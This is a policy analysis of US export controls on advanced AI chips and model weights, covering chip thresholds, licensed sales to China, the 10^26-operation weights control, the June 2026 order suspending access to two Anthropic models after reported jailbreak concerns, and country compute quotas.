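The chip is 81 points, or 0.4 percent, below the performance limit. It runs at up to 2,100 megahertz, and a version 9 megahertz faster would not qualify. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s is about 8 percent below the bandwidth limit.

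| Chip | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the bandwidth limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, is well above both limits. BIS could have set the TPP limit at 30,000 and the same chips in this table would have qualified, but the 21,000 it chose left manufacturers almost no room to design a chip faster than the MI325X for China. BIS appears to have based the limit on existing chips, the reverse of what happened with the H20, which NVIDIA designed to fit a limit the government had already set.

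NVIDIA could make a new chip about a third faster than the H200 on both measures and still fall below the limits. According to BIS's summary, the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared, which would exclude such a chip, but the regulatory text does not repeat that condition. The text does require applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, and its volume cap allows no exports of a new chip until American customers have bought some.

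### The conditions on volume, testing and customers

Under that cap, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a product it sends to China and Macau will be at most 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The US total is counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. In its preamble, BIS describes the cap in terms of shipments instead of TPP, but for identical chips the result is the same. If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s to US customers for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

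The cap depends on the chip's past sales in the United States. A chip that sold well there for two years has a larger allowance than one with similar performance that sold poorly. The cap also stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capability would not exceed that of the United States, and the cap is a conservative test of that because it excludes all the Blackwell chips that American companies own.

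The supply condition is harder to verify. An applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related versions of one manufacturing process. As long as Blackwell is in short supply, one could argue that every wafer used for H200s displaces chips an American customer wanted. NVIDIA could reply that the bottleneck is packaging or memory, or that it is selling existing stock. BIS promised to check certifications routinely but did not explain how it would settle such a dispute.

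A testing laboratory must also examine every shipment before it leaves the country, though it may test a sample if it chooses the sample itself. The lab must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity in the package. BIS can disqualify a lab "at any time and for any reason". An exporter using that lab then loses case-by-case review until it finds another, so BIS has a simple way to slow sales without changing the rule.

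Apart from the testing that confirms what the chip is, the conditions concern who will use it. The applicant confirms that no military or weapons user is involved. It also passes on the buyer's procedures for screening customers, describes the buyer's physical security, and lists any cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before passing model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the license application. BIS has few ways to observe any of this inside a Chinese data center. The conditions are probably most useful as grounds for refusing a doubtful buyer or for cutting one off after a leak.

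The H200 is still in 3A090.a, so the rule changed only how BIS is likely to decide a license application. Few companies pay to prepare an application that BIS has said it will presumably refuse, and BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year. The approvals that followed covered far more chips than that figure suggests.

### What has been licensed and shipped

Commerce approved the export of 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says the approvals came within a six-month period.

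Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as do Baidu and BYD, which were also approved buyers. Being listed does not by itself establish a breach of the condition on military users, because the list and the EAR's definition of a "military end user" are separate legal categories. Some of the buyers also joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Still, the Commerce and Defense departments reached quite different judgments about the same companies within a year.

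Far fewer chips have arrived. On July 14, six months after the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

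One reason was that the Chinese government decides on H200 imports case by case, and by August it had let in only small shipments. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tencent's share was a small part of the number the US allows it to buy, but almost five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

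James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China also required companies to keep outside the mainland most of the chips they were licensed to buy. This is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which eases review only for end users located in China or Macau. If Tencent wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. Companies may be able to satisfy both governments by keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR.

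Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number licensed. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that NVIDIA was no longer shipping them, but she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

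### The case for selling and the case against

BIS justified the January rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority and to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". This is a little odd, since selling a rival better chips does not obviously preserve a lead over it. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, defending sales of the H20 in July 2025, had argued that if Chinese developers can buy decent American chips, they will keep writing software for them and become dependent on American technology, while Huawei loses the customers it needs in order to improve. Lutnick called the H20 NVIDIA's fourth-best chip. The H200 is harder to play down because it belongs to the generation just before Blackwell.

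The administration also wants the president to keep control of the decision. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the House bill on chip sales "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". On this view, access to chips is useful in negotiations but loses that value if Congress fixes the terms.

Critics of the sales focus on what China could do with the chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the Chinese Communist Party would probably overtake the United States in AI if NVIDIA's chips "were sold freely" to it. Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, objected to the sales because of the chips' potential military uses. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that expert witnesses at a January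 hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that access to more American chips could greatly speed up its AI and military programs.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese factories can already make as many good chips as the country wants, an H200 mainly takes a sale from Huawei, and Lutnick's argument holds. If they can't, which seems more likely for chips of this class, Chinese companies will use the H200s along with every domestic chip they can get, and the sale adds to China's total computing power.

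Beijing's behavior weakens both arguments somewhat. China is rationing imports and steering companies toward domestic suppliers, which suggests it is trying to avoid the dependence that the administration hoped to create. The rationing has also kept the military and commercial gains that critics feared much smaller than the licenses would have allowed. But the United States does not control the rationing, and China could end it while the licenses are still valid.

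### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted a one-page notice, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirming that sales of American chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China need a license. It was hard to tell whether such sales had needed one during the previous year.

BIS had originally put this headquarters requirement in section 744.23 for all advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule moved only the part covering the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a, into section 742.6 and merged it with the new worldwide license requirement. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the older requirement for those chips existed only in a provision that BIS no longer planned to enforce in full.

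Read at its broadest, the promise would have let a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia buy Blackwell chips without a license. The subsidiary would still have needed one for a less powerful chip in 3A090.b, because that requirement had stayed in section 744.23. BIS can hardly have intended such an absurd result. According to the guidance, the promise covers the worldwide requirement only if the buyer has neither its headquarters nor an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

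Lawyers emphasized different aspects of the guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* treats the requirement as having remained fully in force, while Crowell & Moring (2026) write that the guidance closed an ambiguity. Critics thought the gap had been real. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that NVIDIA's best chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, though nobody could say how many.

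Tom's Hardware relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips and linked it to a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence for the claim because American and Malaysian companies were also building data centers there, and shipment totals do not show who owns the buyer.

The administration was divided, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023, but some officials privately suspected that BIS's own decisions had opened a gap. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington two days before the notice.

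BIS has the better legal argument. Announcing that an agency will not enforce a regulation does not repeal it, and the text of section 742.6 had required a license all along. But exporters plan around what an agency says it will enforce, and BIS took more than a year to explain an exception it could have stated in one sentence of the original announcement. A company facing a penalty for a sale in late 2025 could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

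BIS seems to have expected that some chips were already in place. It said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. This matters because the EAR generally prohibit people from using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. BIS gave sellers no such relief and only referred them to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

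The rule of November 19, 2026 mostly removes the uncertainty for new sales in the region. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A seller in Singapore can no longer avoid the license requirement by showing that its customer has no Chinese parent.

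## Thresholds for model weights, and the 2026 order that used none

In January 2025, BIS set a numerical threshold for AI models as well as chips, adding to the control list the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. BIS never required anyone to comply. In June 2026, Commerce restricted two models by sending their developer, Anthropic, a letter that named the models and used no threshold.

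### What the entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the bureau chose to control weights. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, and competitors can usually reconstruct them more easily than they can train new weights. Anyone who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Officials expected more capable models to help people without expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Weights are also easier to smuggle than chips because someone can send a copy abroad in moments.

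The new entry, 4E091, covered "closed-weight" models, whose developers don't release the weights, if training took at least 10^26 mathematical operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the count included pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, and any later training. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the count excluded collecting and curating the data.

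Developers would have needed a license to send these weights to any country. According to the rule text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would have presumed denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. Companies headquartered in one of those 19 places could have used a license exception instead, and could also have stored weights elsewhere, except in Macau or a D:5 country, if the facility met strict security standards.

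One of those standards applied to any interface through which an outsider could extract the weights in six months or less. The operator had to restrict such an interface to a narrow set of functions. For a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, the standard covered any interface that could output more than about 63 kilobytes per second.

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this claim, because it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of it or whether they would accept it.

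The entry restricted who could hold the weights, not who could use the model. Most customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), sending text and receiving text back while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS's conditions for approved data centers expressly allowed them to offer API access.

### What 10^26 operations means

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

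training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters that are active for each token.

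A model with 1 trillion parameters reaches the limit after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12 ≈ 10^26.

Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, whose developers published the necessary figures, fall well short of the threshold. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, and DeepSeek released those of V3 a few months later.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the limit |
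| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example at the limit | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The roughly 10,000 H200s that Tencent had received by August 2026 would need about 290 days at the same efficiency.

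Any count of the models now above the 10^26 limit is uncertain, and it is least reliable for the large closed models that 4E091 was meant to cover. Our World in Data uses a database from the research group Epoch AI that covers more than 3,700 models and records their training compute. But the companies with the largest closed models rarely publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders have to estimate them.

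### The open-weight exclusion and the rising limit

The EAR do not apply to technology that its owner has published, so 4E091 excluded every model with openly available weights. A company therefore needed a license to send a powerful model to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights on the internet, where anyone could download them, including the Chinese military. A practical reason for the exclusion is that a license requirement achieves little after publication. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

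BIS did not want to restrict closed models that were no better than what anyone could download, so it let the limit rise with the strongest open model. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model as capable as the best open one. BIS would judge capability by combining the results of widely used benchmarks, which the rule did not name. If the best open model had needed 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though it exceeded the original limit.

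A Chinese developer could have raised the American limit this way, because the exclusion did not depend on who published the open model.

The adjustment worked badly if the best open model had been trained efficiently. If that model needed only 10^25 operations, the exemption covered closed models below 10^25, which the entry did not control anyway. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still have required a license, even if it scored worse than the open one. Gibson Dunn describes the exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, which is probably what BIS intended, but the text compared numbers of training operations.

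Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt. ArentFox Schiff notes that developers could also rely on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The firm thought companies might find the comparison with open models difficult.

BIS needed another rule for companies that start with an open model, train it further and keep the result private. According to ArentFox Schiff, such a model stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

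- 2.5 × 10^25 operations
- 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

The two amounts are equal when the open model took exactly 10^26 operations to train, so the percentage matters only for open models that took more. If a company added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25, the result would be exempt even though the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. If it added 3 × 10^25, the result would not be exempt.

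Fine-tuning a closed model did not exempt it from the controls. For foreign-made weights, BIS specified that a model remained controlled after fine-tuning or "quantization", which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

### Why BIS chose compute

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Over the previous decade, leading developers had increased the compute and data used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude, and much of AI's progress had come with that growth. BIS thought the risks might be most acute in the largest and most advanced models available at any given time.

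Compute also has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can plan for a license. A test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A limit on compute also complements the limits on chips, because reaching 10^26 operations takes a very large cluster.

Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, told BIS in a comment on the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that regulating models by a limit of 10^26 operations seemed misguided. There are at least four reasons to doubt the measure.

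Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the compute limit, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model performed comparably to leading American models of 2024. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then by January 2027 a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model that would have taken 4 × 10^26 two years earlier. To keep controlling the same abilities, BIS would have to lower the limit regularly, but the automatic adjustment in 4E091 could only raise it.

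A high compute limit may still pick out the leading models of the day, because the companies with the largest clusters can use the same improvements. It is much worse at keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach for several years.

A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute when it runs, either to write out a long chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and pick the best. This compute does not count as training compute. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, a thousand answers of 100,000 tokens each take about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the limit. Whoever holds the weights can supply that compute after the export, so chip controls probably restrict it more than a limit on training compute does.

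**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the limit. The student will usually be weaker overall, but it may keep much of the teacher's skill at particular tasks. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, which it can buy through an API. BIS excluded data collection from the count, but it's unclear whether that exclusion would cover the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

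**Verification.** An exporter can check a chip's TPP against its data sheet and measure the chip, but nobody can work out a model's training compute from its weights alone, because they show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025), whose AI rules also use training compute, describes two ways to estimate it, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The two agree reasonably well for DeepSeek-V3. Dividing the formula's 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training phase gives about 343 trillion operations per second per chip. This is 17 percent of the H800's 8-bit peak, which is plausible for a training run that spent so much time on communication.

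DeepSeek published its figures, but a company with a closed model might give BIS only the size of its cluster and the length of the training run. On 100,000 H100s, a 30-day run amounts to 7.7 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent of peak speed and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50 percent. BIS would need the company's internal records to know whether the model exceeded the limit.

Verification is probably the least serious of these problems, since BIS can demand records and penalize false statements. Distillation and more efficient training are harder to deal with, because a developer could accurately report training compute far below the limit for a model with the abilities that worried BIS.

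### Twenty-two months without enforcement

Developers had until May 15, 2025, to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the agency wanted to give the industry predictability. According to the rule, the delay gave companies time to learn the requirements and comment on them. The agency's official record lists 67 comments.

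Two days before the deadline, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Commerce objected to the whole rule as a burden on innovation and did not publish a separate assessment of the 10^26 limit.

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the entry from the EAR on November 19, 2026. It had been on the control list for 22 months without binding anyone, so there is no evidence of how many licenses developers would have sought or how often BIS would have disputed their figures. The entry was still there in June 2026, when Commerce decided to restrict two models by letter.

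### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of the company's Mythos 5 model. Because Mythos 5 had strong cybersecurity abilities, Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards meant to stop people from misusing those abilities. A jailbreak is a method of getting around such safeguards.

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told the White House on June 11 about concerns that users could bypass the safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met the next morning. Over about 24 hours, officials tried to persuade Anthropic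 to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

They failed, and Commerce sent its letter that afternoon. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The order could reach people in the United States because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS's 2025 control on model weights, 4E091, exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favored places. An engineer from India with a permanent job at Anthropic could have worked on a covered model's weights under the 2025 rule, but could not even use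 Fable 5 under the 2026 order.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models available. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, explains that the company could not sort users by nationality in real time. As a result, Americans also lost access, although the order applied only to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

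### The two accounts

The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. According to Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models. A senior official gave a different reason in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Foreign military use is a familiar ground for requiring an export license. The official's complaint may explain why the government acted so suddenly, but it is a weak argument for barring every foreigner.

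Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

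The company also said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic did not promise that nobody would ever find one. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, monitor use, and keep customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were sufficient reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a model.

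This argument is strong if the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed was the basis for the order. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government has not released its evidence and the letter did not give Anthropic the details. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing the problem as small. Still, the government had the burden of justifying an order this broad, and it did not do so publicly.

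By June 27 the government had partially lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). In a June 30 letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. But the agreement on safeguards also fits the government's account, if Anthropic fixed a real weakness.

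### The legal basis

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely relied on ECRA and its power to send "is informed" letters. Commerce had never before used such a letter to keep a product from foreigners everywhere.

The analysis links the power to weapons of mass destruction. The risk reportedly described in Lutnick's letter seems closer to section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence users and also lets BIS impose a license requirement by individual notice. That section would naturally support blocking a Chinese intelligence agency, but it is harder to see how it justifies blocking a nurse in Canada, unless Commerce thought Anthropic could not tell the two apart.

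It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A customer who uses Fable 5 through an API receives text, while the weights and software stay where they are. Commerce could argue that the answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but most answers plainly don't. It could also make the much broader claim that ECRA lets it regulate access to a dangerous capability.

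No court ruled on these questions, because Anthropic complied and the order ended after 18 days. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because actions under ECRA are exempt from APA review. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to establish a transparent process based on technical facts.

### From one order to a licensing system

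Earlier that month, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to their strongest models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A Just Security article argues that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory system because it did not invoke a statute that would allow one.

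The letter to Anthropic showed developers what could happen if they did not cooperate. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration had pressed OpenAI to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued the same day that the voluntary program had become an involuntary approval system in practice.

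The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, lists some of what the public still did not know in October:

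- which models the framework covers
- who has access to the framework itself
- whether developers in it may still share models with foreign governments

"Licensing system" seems a fair description of how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI that June, since both needed its agreement to offer a new model freely. How well the description fits the August framework is less certain, because outsiders cannot read the framework's terms. A developer that signs up may really be free to refuse a request, or it may expect a letter like Anthropic's if it refuses.

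### A published limit compared with a named product

| | 4E091 | Order of June 12, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Closed weights and at least 10^26 training operations | The names of two models |
| What it restricted | Transfers of weights | Any access by foreign nationals |
| Developer's permanent foreign staff | Exempt at companies from favored places | Barred |
| Public text | Yes | No |
| Time allowed for compliance | About four months | None |
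| Outcome | Never enforced, removed after 22 months | Lifted after 18 days |

The order was faster to impose. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release and about a day after Jassy's warning. A published limit can work even earlier, because a developer can see before launch that it will need a license. But 4E091 would not have delayed Fable 5 even if BIS had enforced it, since Anthropic was selling access and keeping the weights. The number of training operations also does not measure how easily users can jailbreak a model. Officials who learn of a specific weakness after release need a power to respond that no general threshold provides.

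The order gave companies much less notice than the 2025 rule. Anthropic had to withdraw a product from customers within hours, and other developers could not tell what would prompt a similar letter to them. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that approval now depended on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The 2025 rule gave companies a formula and months to apply it, although its comparison with the best open model would have left some of them unsure too.

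The order also raised doubts about equal treatment. Just Security notes that Commerce did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, which led some to suspect the government was targeting it. Nothing in the public record proves that, and officials pressed OpenAI to limit its release two weeks later. But OpenAI could negotiate a limited launch, while Anthropic had to shut down products that people were already using. Commerce could have answered the suspicion more easily if it had announced a standard for jailbreaks and tested both companies' models against it.

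A compute limit treats companies equally in a narrower sense. Two models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would both have fallen under 4E091, even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none. The June executive order may eventually lead to a better measure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the order lays the groundwork for a government benchmark that could show when a model's abilities have become dangerous. A published limit on that benchmark would give developers notice and would be tied more closely to risk than a compute limit is. While the framework remains secret, though, a developer cannot know what result would require it to hold back a model.

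## Limits on total computing power: country quotas and remote access

Entry 3A090 limits each chip's score but not how many chips a buyer can gather, and developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. BIS has tried twice to limit total computing power. In January 2025 it gave most countries a quota, which it never enforced. In November 2026 it limited how much computing power a data center may provide without a license to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

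### What a limit per chip leaves out

Ten thousand H20s have a combined TPP of 23.7 million, about the same as 1,500 H100s. Until BIS sent its letter to NVIDIA in April 2025, a Chinese company could buy that many without a license, because each chip scored just below the limits. In countries where 3A090 chips needed no license, companies could also buy any number of chips above the limits. Under the 2023 rule, for example, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy 100,000 H100s.

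In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it had started with limits on individual chips. It had concluded that military and intelligence services in countries like China could make harmful use of even a small number of chips. Its 2022 supercomputer rule did limit total computing power, but only for machines in China and certain other places. Outside countries like China, BIS worried mainly about large clusters, which are needed to train the most advanced models, and about chips ending up with the wrong owner. According to press and other public reports that BIS considered credible, Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

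A company can also get computing power by renting time on chips it doesn't own. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly dealt with purchases, and BIS left rentals largely unregulated until November 2026.

### The quotas of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, to any country. BIS then relaxed the requirement for some destinations, which produced three tiers of countries.

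| Destination | Treatment of 3A090.a chips |
| --- | --- |
| 18 allied countries and territories | No license for companies with headquarters and parents in the group, if they certified how they would use the chips |
| Macau and D:5 countries | Strict rules unchanged |
| All other countries | An exception for small orders, a quota for larger ones, and more for approved data centers |

The allied group included Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal and Austria were in the middle group with India, Switzerland and Singapore.

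Each country in the middle group had a quota of about 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. The exception for small orders covered about 26.9 million TPP, provided the exporter notified BIS. Dividing by the H100's score converts these figures into chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s

BIS wanted the small-order limit to be well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 1,700 H100s it allowed would take 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlling model weights. But that many chips could still do substantial training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which is only 20 percent more computing power than the exception allowed if the H800 matched the H100's TPP.

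The country quota is harder to reconcile with BIS's aims. BIS said it would let users in these countries develop any model "short of the frontier". But a country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in about 59 days. BIS may have expected many buyers to share each quota, or the frontier to move well past 10^26 by 2027.

The quota was also the same for India as for Luxembourg. BIS counted exports against it starting January 13, 2025, four months before anyone had to comply, so a rush of orders that spring would have used up part of a country's allowance for 2027.

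Data centers that wanted more chips could apply to become "validated end users". BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024 to let approved ones receive chips without a license for each shipment, in return for security measures. The AI Diffusion Rule split it into "universal" and "national" versions. The quota was partly an incentive, because BIS hoped that companies short of chips would agree to its security conditions to get more.

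The rule addressed rentals of computing power in two places. First, a company in the allied group had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent customers from outside the group enough computing power to train a model covered by the weights control. Even a German cloud company would have had to ask BIS before renting that much to a Polish developer. Second, the rule included guidance for cloud providers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could in some cases be aiding and abetting a violation, and should ask whether its customer intended to export the trained model.

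### Protests and eighteen months on paper

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The allies' anger is easy to understand, because the rule divided the EU's single market into two classes of buyer. A Polish university had to share a fixed national allowance with every other large buyer in Poland, though nobody had accused the university of diverting chips. American sellers stood to lose any order that exceeded a quota.

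BIS had anticipated some of this, acknowledging in the rule that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad. It thought a worldwide license requirement was justified despite these drawbacks because the government would learn where large clusters were and who used them. A quota also caps the number of chips that can leak from a country where the government does not know which buyers are dishonest, but it restricts honest buyers just as much.

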